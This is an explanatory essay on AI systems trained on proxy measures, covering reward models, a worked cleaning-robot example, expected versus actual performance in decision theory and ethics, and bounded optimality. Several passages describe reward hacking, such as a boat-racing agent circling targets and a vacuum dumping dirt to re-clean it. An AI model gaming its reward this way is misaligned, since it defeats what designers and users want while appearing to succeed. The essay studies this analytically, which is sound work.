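# Expected and realised objectives in AI systems trained on proxy measures

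## Intention, proxy, belief and outcome

Designers of AI systems can rarely write down everything they want. Instead, they build a system to score well on a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for what they want, such as the number of tests a program passes or a score learned from people's choices between answers. The *intended objective* is what the designer wants, represented as a value for each possible outcome, whether or not anyone can state it. The proxy can differ from this objective. The result can also differ from what the system expected, because the system has to act before the results are in and can at most maximise the score it expects given its beliefs about the world. A disappointing result may therefore come from a poor proxy, false beliefs, bad luck or a mixture, and a repair that suits one cause can do nothing about another.

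### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from *reinforcement learning*, a family of methods for training a system to make a series of decisions. In the standard picture, which Murphy (2024) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning*, an *agent* takes actions and an *environment*, meaning everything the agent acts on, responds with observations. The agent's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does after each possible history of observations.

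A *reward function* assigns a score to states or outcomes. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat whose reward function gives 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches a heater on and off at random. Over many trials, heating the room only when it is cold earns more reward, and the thermostat settles on roughly that policy. The people in the room presumably want comfort at a tolerable price, but the reward function includes neither. The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, usually discounted for delay. In Murphy's illustration, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17.

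An agent usually cannot be certain what its actions will lead to, so it needs a way to compare them. The *expected value* of an action is the average of its possible scores, each weighted by its probability. Murphy states the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, an instance of the principle of maximum expected utility. The weights are the environment's true probabilities, which Murphy notes the agent usually does not know. In practice, the agent uses a *belief state* instead, a set of probabilities over the ways the world might be, which it revises as it receives observations. "Expected reward" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether it is calculated with the environment's probabilities or the agent's.

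For many tasks nobody can write a good reward function by hand, so *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) learns one from people. In Lambert's outline, developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and fit a *reward model*, which predicts those preferences. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model rates them, and training shifts the language model towards higher-rated answers. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". A reward model can be a poor proxy even when all of its training labels are correct, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) counts this among the method's fundamental problems.

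In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) represent a designer's preferences over outcomes as a true reward function $r^*$. Because $r^*$ is too complex to codify, the agent receives a proxy $\hat{r}$, written by hand or learned from data. The agent learns about its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected $\hat{r}$. The environment then produces a single outcome, drawn at random from those the policy makes possible, and $r^*$ measures how much the designer values that outcome.

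### A robot, a floor and two bottles

Suppose a robot can clean a floor with solvent or with water. Solvent is safe on sealed floors but ruins unsealed ones, and the robot cannot tell which kind it is cleaning. Sixty per cent of the floors on its round are sealed, but its program gives a probability of 0.95 that any given floor is. Saying that the robot "believes" a floor is sealed need only mean that its program assigns this probability.

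The proxy is dirt removed. Solvent scores 10 on a sealed floor and 5 on an unsealed one, while water scores 7 on both. The designer also cares about the condition of the floor, so the intended value of solvent is 10 on a sealed floor but -20 on an unsealed one. The intended value of water is 7 on both. The robot believes the floor is sealed with probability 0.95, so it calculates an expected proxy score of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 5 = 9.75 for solvent. This is higher than water's score of 7, so the robot chooses solvent.

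Someone who noticed the damage might try to correct the robot's beliefs, its objective, or both. The expected scores are as follows.

| Probability of a seal | Score the robot maximises | Solvent | Water | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (the robot's) | dirt removed | 9.75 | 7 | solvent |
| 0.60 (true) | dirt removed | 8 | 7 | solvent |
| 0.95 (the robot's) | intended value | 8.5 | 7 | solvent |
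| 0.60 (true) | intended value | -2 | 7 | water |

Correcting only the robot's beliefs or only its objective does not change its behaviour. An engineer who tried the two repairs one at a time, and undid each when it failed, could wrongly conclude that neither the beliefs nor the objective contributed to the ruined floors. Measured by dirt removed, solvent beats water whenever the probability of a seal is above 0.4. Measured by intended value, that probability has to be above 0.9. The robot's estimate of 0.95 is above both thresholds, so it chooses solvent under either objective. The true probability of 0.6 is between them, so a robot that knew it would choose solvent to maximise dirt removed but water to maximise intended value.

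In this example, the proxy ranks the actions as the designer would. It puts solvent above water on a sealed floor, and water above solvent, 7 to 5, on an unsealed one. If the robot had a sensor that always detected the seal, it would clean every floor as the designer wishes, with an average intended value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8, without any change to its objective. The proxy gets the size of the loss on an unsealed floor wrong, but this matters only when the robot is unsure whether the floor is sealed. A designer who checked only whether the proxy ranked the right action first on each type of floor would find no fault in it.

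### Reward hacking

A system that does well by the proxy and badly by the intended objective is usually said to be *reward hacking*. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe it in nearly those words in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) offer what they call its first formal definition, and describe it as a phenomenon in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance by the true reward function. Despite the word "hacking", the definition does not require cunning. In a well-known 2016 case, an agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners found that it could score more by circling through the same three targets than by finishing the race.

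Whether a policy does "badly" depends on what it is compared with. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares it with a reference policy, and counts it as hacking the proxy if it scores higher than the reference by the proxy but lower by the true reward. If the reference policy is to clean with water, the cleaning robot's use of solvent counts as hacking, because under the true probabilities solvent scores higher on dirt removed (8 against 7) but lower on intended value (-2 against 7). The result depends on the choice of reference, and Marklund and colleagues object that a single reference doesn't measure how bad a policy is, so a policy that falls just short of the reference is classed with one that wrecks everything. The objection has some practical weight, since most published examples of reward hacking are harmless.

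Not every action that a designer regrets meets the definition. The robot in the third row of the table, which has the corrected objective but the uncorrected belief, ruins as many floors as the others. It isn't hacking, because it pursues exactly what the designer wants but is wrong about floors. The definition also depends on how a policy performs on average, not on the result of a single job. If the floor happens to have its seal, solvent scores 10 by both measures, but the policy that chose it still does well by the proxy and badly by the intended objective on average.

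### Splitting the gap between forecast and result

How far, then, does the result fall from what the robot expected, and which fault accounts for how much? The following split is bookkeeping for the example rather than a result from the literature. Write $o$ for the outcome that occurs, $E_{\text{true}}$ for an average that uses the true probabilities and $E_{\text{robot}}$ for one that uses the robot's, all for the action the robot takes. Start from the realised intended value, subtract the robot's expected proxy score, and insert two intermediate quantities, each once with a plus and once with a minus:

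$$r^*(o) - E_{\text{robot}}[\hat{r}] = \underbrace{\big(r^*(o) - E_{\text{true}}[r^*]\big)}_{\text{luck}} + \underbrace{\big(E_{\text{true}}[r^*] - E_{\text{true}}[\hat{r}]\big)}_{\text{proxy error}} + \underbrace{\big(E_{\text{true}}[\hat{r}] - E_{\text{robot}}[\hat{r}]\big)}_{\text{belief error}}$$

*Luck* is the difference between what happened and what happens on average. *Proxy error* is the difference between the expected intended value and the expected proxy score, both calculated with the true probabilities. *Belief error* is the difference between the proxy score the robot expects and the score it would expect if it used the true probabilities.

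For solvent the proxy error is -2 - 8 = -10 and the belief error is 8 - 9.75 = -1.75, whatever the floor turns out to be. On a sealed floor the luck is 10 - (-2) = 12, and the identity reads

0.25 = 12 - 10 - 1.75.

The robot forecast 9.75 and the designer received 10. Anyone who compared the two would call the system well calibrated and its objective sound, when a large piece of good luck has covered a proxy error of nearly the same size. On an unsealed floor the luck is -20 - (-2) = -18 and the identity reads

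-29.75 = -18 - 10 - 1.75.

This result looks like a disastrous design failure, but more than half of the shortfall is bad luck. Over many floors the luck averages out to zero (0.6 × 12 = 7.2 and 0.4 × 18 = 7.2), which leaves an average shortfall of 11.75 per floor. Intended values alone, however many are recorded, are not enough to work out how much of that comes from the proxy and how much from the robot's beliefs. Someone also has to log the proxy score for the same jobs. The average proxy score will approach 8, which is 1.75 below the robot's forecast, because of its beliefs, and 10 above the average intended value, because of the proxy.

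The division also depends on the order of the steps. If one changes the objective first, while keeping the robot's probabilities, the proxy error is only 8.5 - 9.75 = -1.25, and the move to the true probabilities then contributes -2 - 8.5 = -10.5. The total is the same, but almost all of the loss is now attributed to the robot's beliefs instead of the proxy. Both calculations are correct. The proxy overrates solvent by 25 points on an unsealed floor, and the robot assigns such floors a probability of one in twenty when the true probability is two in five. Of the 11.75 points lost, 8.75 arise only because both faults are present. An advantage of the order used in the identity is that its proxy error does not depend on the robot's beliefs, so a designer can estimate it without inspecting the robot's internals.

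Much theoretical work on proxies sets some of these terms to zero. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues assume that the agent knows the true environment, which removes belief error, and they measure its performance as an average over outcomes, which removes luck, so only proxy error remains. This is a sensible way to study very capable agents, but the results may not carry over to systems that still get facts wrong. The subtraction also assumes that the proxy and the intended objective are measured in the same units, as they are by construction in the example. There is no fixed way to convert tests passed into the worth of a piece of software, so in that case the identity can help organise a diagnosis but cannot be used to calculate the terms.

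So far the robot has followed its program by computing the expected dirt removed and choosing the action with the larger figure. Trained systems may not work this way. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers often train a system by reinforcement learning, stop early and deploy it with frozen parameters. They note that such a system does not explicitly optimise an objective once in use, though some researchers worry that it may behave as if it did. Suppose the cleaning robot had trained only on sealed floors, where solvent always scored highest. It might have learned only to use solvent. It would then use solvent on an unsealed floor even with a perfect sensor, although the proxy favours water by 7 to 5. There is thus a fourth gap, between the proxy and what the system pursues. This gap includes *goal misgeneralisation*, the competent pursuit in new conditions of a goal that matched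 the intended one only in training. We can account for the gap by replacing $\hat{r}$ in the belief error with $g$, the score that the system acts as if it were maximising, and adding the term $E_{\text{true}}[\hat{r}] - E_{\text{true}}[g]$.

The robot example raises several questions. One is whether the robot decided well on the sealed floor, where the outcome was good, and whether the textbook standard of rationality, which asks for the best expected performance, is the right way to judge it. If it is, the expectation could be calculated with the robot's probabilities or the designer's. Other questions are how much outcomes worsen as a system gets better at maximising a fixed proxy, and why the option with the best estimate tends to disappoint even when the estimates are unbiased. A robot might treat "dirt removed" as evidence of what its designer wants instead of as the final objective,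 and it matters whether its score depends on the state of the floor or on its dirt sensor's reading. People who train such systems have to choose between rewarding results, forecasts and human judgements of either, without knowing for certain what the trained system will pursue on floors it has never seen. Once the floors have been cleaned, someone must decide whether to judge the robot by their condition or by how it chose.

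## Expected or actual performance as the standard of a good decision

On the usual textbook account in AI, a decision is good if it had the best expected performance when the agent made it, however things turned out. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defend this account in "Intelligent Agents", the second chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), with an argument about what a designer can reasonably ask for. Moral philosophers have also debated whether what people ought to do depends on expected or actual results, and some of their cases are harder than the textbook's.

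### Russell and Norvig's rational agent

Russell and Norvig call everything an agent has perceived so far its *percept sequence*. A *performance measure* is an external standard that scores what happens in the environment. According to a later edition of *Intelligent Agents*, what is rational at a given time depends on four things:

- the performance measure;
- the agent's prior knowledge of the environment;
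- the actions the agent can perform;
- the percept sequence to date.

A rational agent selects, for each possible percept sequence, the action with the highest expected performance, given the evidence in that sequence and the agent's built-in knowledge. If $h$ is the percept sequence, $K$ the built-in knowledge and $U$ the performance measure, the agent chooses

$$a^*(h) \in \arg\max_{a} \; E[\,U \mid h, K, a\,],$$

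where $a$ ranges over the actions available to it. The expectation rests on what the agent has perceived and knows, and leaves out facts that only an onlooker has.

A change to any of the four can change which action is rational. The later edition describes a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It sucks up dirt if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. If the measure awards one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, no other agent has a higher expected score. Once both squares are clean, the machine keeps moving back and forth, but this does not lower its score. If the measure also deducts a point for each move, this movement reduces its score from two points a step to one, and a better agent would stop as soon as it was sure that both squares were clean.

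Russell and Norvig want the measure to come from outside the agent because an agent that graded itself could succeed by deluding itself, like a person who decides after losing a prize that they never wanted it. The definition covers only what the agent does, so a calculator that displays correct square roots meets it without representing a goal internally. Actual performance still matters, since the measure is applied to the states that occur. The agent maximises the expected score because it cannot yet know the actual one.

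Russell and Norvig illustrate the difference between expected and actual performance with a pedestrian on the Champs-Élysées who sees an old friend across the street. There is no traffic, so he starts to cross, and a cargo door falls off a passing airliner and kills him. They hold that he acted rationally, since most such crossings succeed and he could not have foreseen the door. In the later edition's terms, a rational agent maximises expected performance, while a perfect agent maximises actual performance and so would not have crossed. Russell and Norvig add that a pedestrian with door-detecting radar or a steel cage around him would do better than this one without being any more rational.

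### The design argument

This may look like leniency towards agents, but Russell and Norvig say that fairness is not the only reason for it. Nobody could build an agent that always does what turns out best, short of an improvement in crystal balls. Their argument has this form:

1. A specification for an agent must be one that some design can meet.
2. An agent can act only on its percepts and its built-in knowledge.
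3. The action that turns out best depends on facts that the percepts and the knowledge do not settle.
4. So no design can guarantee the action that turns out best, and a designer cannot use that as the specification.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If two situations look the same to an agent until it acts, but different actions are best in each, the agent must sometimes choose wrongly, because it will either do the same thing in both or choose at random with the same odds. The cleaning robot has this problem on every floor as long as it cannot detect the seal. Always picking the better cleaner would give an average intended value of 8.8 per floor, but without a sensor the robot can average at most 7, by using water everywhere.

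The first premise is true of specifications but not of every standard that a designer might find useful. A railway can count accidents and prefer the signalling system with fewer, even though no system guarantees zero. Similarly, a designer can use the figure of 8.8 to see that a seal sensor is worth up to 1.8 points per floor. The premise also causes trouble for the expected standard, because no machine can calculate the exact expectations for most practical problems. Even for chess, Russell and Norvig estimate that a table listing the right action for every percept sequence would need about $35^{100}$ entries. Someone who applied the premise strictly would have to adopt *bounded optimality*, which requires only the best program that a given machine can run.

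The second premise holds at the moment of action, but the designer chose much of what is fixed by then. Russell and Norvig discuss a clock whose owner takes it from California to Australia. The clock then shows the wrong time, but they don't fault it because it could not perceive the move. A manufacturer who knew about the trip, however, could have built in the correction. An agent can therefore do well even when judged in hindsight if its designer knows enough in advance. Excusing the agent for what it could not perceive also does not excuse a designer who left out an obvious sensor.

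The third premise fails where the agent has all the relevant information, as the calculator does. There the action with the best expected result is also the one that turns out best, so the designer doesn't have to choose between the two standards. There may also not always be a fact about which action would have turned out best. To say that water would have been better than solvent, one has to say what would have happened with water. If the action not taken would have set off a chance process, like a coin that nobody tossed, there may be no fact about how it would have come out. Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, calls the foundations of objective consequentialism, which judges acts by their actual consequences, "highly dubious". One of the solutions he considers is to appeal to the probabilities of consequences instead. If he is right about the foundations,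 a specification based on hindsight is sometimes undefined as well as impossible to meet.

The argument rules out actual performance as the standard without establishing expected performance as the replacement. A designer could instead ask for the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad, which also depends only on what the agent perceives and knows. The usual reason for preferring expectation is that an agent with accurate probabilities, facing many similar and independent choices, will average close to the expected score. This reason is weaker for a single choice with irreversible consequences. Expectation also ignores how scores vary around their average. The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* compares a vacuum cleaner that does a mediocre job all the time with one that works energetically but takes long breaks. If their average scores are the same, a designer who prefers the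 steady machine has to write that preference into the performance measure.

### Crossing without looking

Russell and Norvig argue that a standard based only on what the agent has perceived does not reward ignorance. An agent that steps into a busy road without looking has no percept of the approaching truck, but it still acts irrationally, for two reasons. First, given what it knows about busy roads, the risk of crossing without looking is too great. Second, looking is one of its available actions and has a higher expected score than stepping out.

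As a made-up example, suppose a safe crossing is worth 1, staying put is worth 0, being hit is worth -1,000, and looking subtracts 0.1 from the result. Suppose also that a truck is coming with probability 0.01, and that looking always reveals it.

| Action | Road clear | Truck coming | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross without looking | 1 | -1,000 | -9.01 |
| Look, and cross only if clear | 0.9 | -0.1 | 0.89 |
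| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Looking first has the higher expected score because trucks are common enough to outweigh the points lost by looking. If the probability of a truck were one in 100,000, crossing at once would have an expected score of about 0.99, against 0.90 for looking first. Falling cargo doors are rarer still, so a pedestrian who scanned the sky before every crossing would lower his expected score. The definition therefore distinguishes the two pedestrians without a separate clause about negligence.

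Looking is not the best action in either column, though. If the road is clear, crossing at once scores 1 and looking scores 0.9. If a truck is coming, staying put scores 0 and looking scores -0.1. Anyone who approved only of the action that turned out best would therefore never approve of looking.

### Jackson's drugs and the miners

Several well-known examples in moral philosophy have this structure. They rely on two senses of "ought", which Parfit (1988) defines in *What We Together Do*. An act is *objectively right* if it is what the agent ought to do given all the morally relevant facts. It is *subjectively right* if it is what the agent ought to do given what they have reason to believe at the time. Someone who had every reason to believe that an act would save your life, but killed you by doing it, acted rightly in the subjective sense and wrongly in the objective sense.

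Such a person, like the pedestrian, is mistaken about the outcome. Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, gave a medical case in which the agent makes no mistake. A doctor can treat a patient with one of three drugs. Drug A will certainly produce a partial cure, worth 8. One of drugs B and C will cure the patient completely, worth 10, and the other will kill him, worth -100. The doctor cannot find out in time which is which, so she gives each a probability of one half of being the cure.

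| Drug | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value (doctor's probabilities) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 10 | -100 | -45 |
| C | -100 | 10 | -45 |

The doctor knows before she acts that B or C, not A, will turn out to be the best choice, but almost everyone agrees that she should give A. B would have a higher expected value than A only if she were more than 98 per cent sure that B was the cure. The exact values don't matter much. *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* (Feldman, 2006) uses 75 for the safe drug and 100 or -100 for the others, and reaches the same ranking.

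The case also rules out the natural compromise of choosing the option most likely to turn out best. A has no chance of turning out best, while B and C each have an even chance, so the compromise would require the doctor to risk the patient's life for two extra points.

Parfit makes the same point with a case like one of Donald Regan's. Some miners are in one of two shafts, A or B, with equal probability, and floodwater is rising. Closing the first gate saves ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing the second does the reverse. Closing a third saves nine wherever they are. The expected numbers saved are five, five and nine. Parfit concludes that a rescuer ought to close the third gate, although this is certain to be objectively wrong.

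Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, thinks the rescuer would not take the verdict back on learning where the miners were. Andrić contrasts this with Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother while doing his best to avoid both, and who judged that he had acted wrongly when he discovered the facts. A rescuer who plays safe and loses one miner can still think the choice was right after learning which shaft the miners were in, and a gamble that saves everyone still looks reckless. This is evidence from intuition, but people tend to judge decisions by their known results (outcome bias), so an intuition that survives a good result deserves some weight. The paper leaves open why Oedipus's case seems to go the other way.

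The miners case also raises a puzzle about language. We ought to block neither shaft, yet it is natural to say that if the miners are in shaft A we ought to block shaft A, and likewise for B. Since they are in one or the other, it seems to follow that we ought to block one of the shafts. Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane respond by restricting *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer q from "if p then q" and p. Andrić offers a less drastic solution. The conditionals are true if they mean only that blocking the right shaft would be the best thing to happen, and nothing follows from that about what we should do when we don't know which shaft it is.

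*Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'* argues that people should not always let what they know about the objectively best act guide them. It uses a *monotonicity* principle, on which anyone who ought to do a specific thing also ought to do the more general thing it involves. If someone objectively ought to block either shaft A or shaft B, but doesn't know which, the principle implies that they objectively ought to block a shaft. They can know this and would be foolish to act on it. *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) instead rejects the principle, because a person who blocks a shaft might block the wrong one and kill everybody. On both views, "block a shaft" is terrible advice, even though the best available act involves blocking one.

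### The case for actual outcomes

Defenders of the actual-outcome standard usually separate wrongness from blame. Graham's *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* describes Chen, who can flip a light switch to help someone look for a wallet. All her evidence indicates that this is harmless, but flipping it would set off a bomb and kill twenty people. An objectivist can hold that Chen acts wrongly if she flips the switch, but that nobody could justly blame her. Graham adds that, given what she believes, she would be blameworthy for refusing.

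This account handles Chen and the pedestrian well but has more difficulty with the doctor, because it implies that she knowingly does wrong. *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* (Smith, 2011) examines an argument that Michael Zimmerman bases on her case. He argues that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong overall. The doctor is conscientious and gives the safe drug, although she knows that it is not the best one. He concludes that giving the safe drug cannot be wrong, and that the actual-outcome standard must therefore be false.

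Smith replies that the same reasoning would refute the expected-value standard. In her example a doctor, Harry, can treat a patient's tremor in two ways or leave it alone. He has no probabilities for any of the outcomes. If he leaves it alone, the patient could at worst lose the use of a foot, which scores -30. If he treats it, she could lose the use of a hand, and the worst scores for the two treatments are -110 and -160. A reliable colleague tells Harry that leaving it alone does not maximise expected value, but not which treatment does. Smith thinks a conscientious Harry would still leave the tremor alone. If so, Zimmerman's reasoning implies that the true standard of obligation is avoiding the worst outcome, and a case with too little information even for that would refute this standard too. Smith concludes that the argument cannot establish any of these standards.

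The example works only for readers who share Smith's view of what Harry should do, and some may not. Smith gives figures to make the colleague's remark plausible. In them, leaving the tremor alone has an expected value of -24 and one of the treatments has 7, so by the colleague's reckoning Harry's caution gives up a lot of expected value. But Harry doesn't have those figures, and Smith needs only the weaker point that an agent may have to act when it cannot work out which option maximises expected value.

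Another defence distinguishes a *criterion of rightness*, which says what makes an act right, from a *decision procedure*, which is a method for choosing one. The usual references are the philosophers R. E. Bales and Peter Railton. On this view, the actual result determines whether the doctor's act was right, but she can still choose by comparing expected values or by any other method that tends to produce good results. She has to accept that in this case the procedure will select an act that fails the criterion. This is awkward but not contradictory, because the criterion and the procedure serve different purposes.

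Feldman argues that defenders of actual outcomes need not concede that expected value is easier to use in practice. Critics of the actual-outcome standard object that nobody can tell which act will turn out best, but Feldman points out that calculating an expected value requires the value and probability of every possible outcome of every alternative. He counts at least 24,000 drugs that a doctor in the United States could prescribe. Pairs alone would make nearly 288 million options, each with thousands of possible outcomes. Supporters of expected value tend to admit this difficulty and allow rough estimates, and Feldman asks why supporters of actual outcomes may not do the same.

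Feldman gives the best reply to the complaint about practicality, but it does not answer the drug case, where the doctor has all the numbers she needs. Both standards can be applied roughly, and they still lead to different drugs. A doctor who guesses which drug will turn out best will choose B or C and kill half of such patients, while one who roughly estimates expected value will choose A and kill none.

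Another argument for actual outcomes concerns why anyone wants the expected standard. Smith observes that omniscient agents would have no reason to use it. The values that go into the expectation are the values of actual results, and the doctor calculates an average only because she doesn't know which result she will get. She should be willing to give up to 2 points for a test that identified the cure, since it would let her score 10 instead of 8. If a pharmacist who knew the answer told her to give B, she would take this as the answer to her original question.

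Some philosophers conclude that "wrong" has two senses and that there is no real dispute. Graham disagrees, because a conscientious person who asks what it would be wrong to do is asking one question. A designer does not need to settle that disagreement, because both standards are useful in design. *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021) describes the objective ought as what an ideal observer would advise and hope for, and the subjective ought as the sensible choice on the available evidence. An agent can follow only the subjective standard while it is acting. The objective standard describes the result the designer wanted, and the designer needs it to decide which outcomes count as successes, how much a better sensor is worth and whether the agent's estimates were good.

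### A rational agent with a bad measure

Both standards take the performance measure as given. Russell and Norvig's example is a vacuum cleaner that its designer scores by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. In the later edition, they point out that a rational agent can maximise this measure by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it on the floor and cleaning it up again. Suppose the floor holds two kilograms of dirt and the machine can collect one kilogram an hour. A machine that only cleans scores 2. If dumping takes no time, a machine that keeps dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again scores 8.

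The vacuum cleaner has accurate information. Its expected and actual scores are both 8, so by this measure it is both rational and perfect. A seal sensor was enough to correct the cleaning robot's behaviour, but no sensor will correct the vacuum cleaner's. Its measure ranks dumping dirt above cleaning without dumping, even when the machine has complete information, so better information could only help it find faster ways to dump the dirt.

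In a footnote to the 1995 edition, Russell and Norvig explain that a designer might still choose such a measure because weighing dirt is easier than determining how clean a floor is. The later edition recommends measuring what one actually wants in the environment instead of how one thinks the agent should behave, for example by giving a point for each clean square at each time step, so that dumping loses points. But a machine that strips the varnish along with the dirt would still get full marks, and the designer would not discover the omission from the definition of rationality. The book's fourth edition criticises the practice of giving machines fixed objectives that their designers have to get right in advance.

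## The agent's expectation and the designer's expectation

The vacuum cleaner that dumped its dirt had a bad performance measure. An agent with a good measure can fail just as badly if its built-in knowledge is wrong, yet it still counts as rational by Russell and Norvig's definition. Someone who assigns different probabilities to the outcomes may think the agent chose poorly.

"Expected performance" can mean at least three different averages, depending on whether it is calculated with the agent's probabilities, the designer's, or the true frequencies in the environment. Suppose the cleaning robot's designer would put the chance of a seal at 0.8, while the robot puts it at 0.95 and the true frequency is 0.6. The expected intended value of solvent is then 4 using the designer's probabilities, 8.5 using the robot's, and -2 using the true frequencies, while water is worth 7 in all three cases.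 The designer would correctly choose water, despite overestimating the value of solvent by six points.

The agent's average helps to predict what the agent will do. The designer has to use their own average when deciding what to build, because they don't know the true probabilities either. The true average determines how well the design will do over many floors, and the designer can estimate it only by having some floors cleaned. It also requires a chance process or a population of cases, since for one floor in a fixed condition the true average is just the result.

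*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) calls a goal subjective if the agent could compute the reward from its own observations, and objective if a designer holds the goal and supplies the reward from outside. The designer may observe more than the agent does. A building manager who inspects the floor a week later can count damage that the robot could not detect, so the manager and the robot can disagree about how well the job was done even if they assign the same value to every outcome.

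### From choosing actions to choosing programs

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), compare four properties that a designer might want an agent to have. A *perfectly rational* agent maximises expected utility at every instant, with the expectation taken over its own beliefs. No such agent exists outside trivial environments, because computing which action to take requires time. A *calculatively rational* agent eventually produces the choice that would have been right when it started to deliberate. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long.

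*Metalevel rationality* takes into account the time spent thinking. For each decision, the agent finds the best combination of a sequence of computations and the action they select. But working out which computations are worth running also takes time, and is often harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian therefore prefer *bounded optimality*, which applies to the whole program instead of to single decisions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the same machine can run has a higher expected score in the environments the designer has in mind.

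To make this exact, they give the designer a set of possible environments and a probability $p(e)$ for each environment $e$. A utility function, external to the agent, scores the history of states that results. Let $V(l, M, e)$ be that score when machine $M$ runs program $l$ in environment $e$, and let $\mathcal{L}_M$ be the set of programs that $M$ can run. Then

$$l_{\text{opt}} \in \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} \sum_{e} p(e)\, V(l, M, e).$$

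Perfect rationality has the same form, except that the maximisation covers every conceivable rule from percept sequences to actions, including rules that no machine can follow in time. A personal computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has $2^{26}$ bits, so it can hold at most $2^{2^{26}}$ programs. At least one of them has the best expected score against a given population of grandmasters under tournament conditions. That program won't play perfect chess, but it would do much better than one that searched every game to its end for the best move, which would still be searching when it lost on time.

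Russell and Subramanian work through a simpler case, in which a machine sorts letters and has to act before the next letter arrives. It can run three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and recommend actions with expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. When it comes, the machine follows the best procedure it has completed. Running the procedures from shortest to longest gives an expected reward of 0.25, because there is a 0.5 chance that only the first finishes in time, a 0.3 chance that the first two do, and no chance that the third does.

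By the same formula, the 5-second procedure alone also scores 0.25, while the 7-second one, which gives the best recommendations, scores only 0.21 because it often runs out of time. On a machine twice as fast, the 7-second procedure scores 0.455 and the 5-second one 0.375. The 7-second procedure also scores highest on the original machine if the deadline always falls at exactly 10 seconds. So the right program depends on the hardware and on what the designer believes about deadlines, though the program itself doesn't need to contain any belief about them.

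Bounded optimality moves the choice from the agent, which picks actions, to the designer, who picks a program. In Russell and Subramanian's basic model the environments are deterministic, so each $V(l, M, e)$ is a realised score, and the only expectation in the formula is the designer's. Without limits on computation this would make little difference, because the best rule would act as if it had started with the designer's probabilities and updated them correctly. But a limited machine may do better with a program that doesn't calculate expectations. If a letter has to go after three seconds, the 5-second procedure will have no answer for it, though the 2-second procedure would have had one. The designer chose the 5-second procedure for its average over all the letters, so this failure doesn't count against the design.

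Russell and Subramanian compare this with the move in moral philosophy from judging single acts to judging general policies. They cite Daniel Dennett's discussion of how a philosophy department should choose PhD students, and agree with him that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating. If a machine can run only finitely many programs, a bounded-optimal one always exists, which answers the objection that perfect rationality is impossible. Someone still has to find that program, though, and Russell and Subramanian do not claim to know the best chess program for their 8-megabyte computer. The problem that deliberation takes time passes from the machine to the designer, whose time is also limited.

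### Whose uncertainty does a prior express?

A *prior* is a set of probabilities that someone holds before seeing the evidence. Papers on learning agents commonly treat the prior as the agent's initial uncertainty. Marklund and colleagues, in the paper that defines catastrophic performance, treat it as the designer's and explain why in an appendix.

One argument against judging a policy by the agent's own prior is that the designer typically supplies that prior, which makes it part of the algorithm, like the planning method or the memory. Because the prior helps determine the policy, judging the policy by it would use one part of the product as the standard for the rest, when the prior should itself be tested. On this argument, someone who wants to know when an AI system would cause a catastrophe should evaluate its policy by the beliefs of the designer or a third party.

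The argument is sound for evaluation. If the cleaning robot's designer installs the belief that 95 per cent of floors are sealed, the robot's use of solvent isn't justified just because it was the best choice given that belief. The agent's prior is still useful for predicting what the agent will do and what evidence would change its behaviour. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on cooperation between people and robots as an example of the usual reading, and a theory of how a robot should learn what a person wants does need to include the robot's uncertainty. The two readings agree when a designer gives the agent an accurate copy of their own beliefs, but differ when the copy is inaccurate, which is the case an evaluator most needs to catch.

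Marklund and colleagues distinguish two sources of the designer's uncertainty. *Empirical uncertainty* is ignorance of how the environment works. *Specification uncertainty* remains even when the designer could in principle write everything down, because writing takes time and effort. Before starting, the designer doesn't know which program would describe the environment correctly, or which reward function would express their preferences. Marklund and colleagues treat uncertainty about the true reward as entirely specification uncertainty.

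The measure of performance applies to a way of designing agents, not to one finished agent. It averages over environments, possible true rewards and the policies that the design process might produce. Suppose a process produces an agent worth 8 with probability 0.9 and an agent worth -50 with probability 0.1. The process scores 0.9 × 8 - 0.1 × 50 = 2.2, even if the agent it produces turns out to be worth 8. This measure suits someone deciding whether to permit a design method, but a buyer considering a particular robot would want to test that robot.

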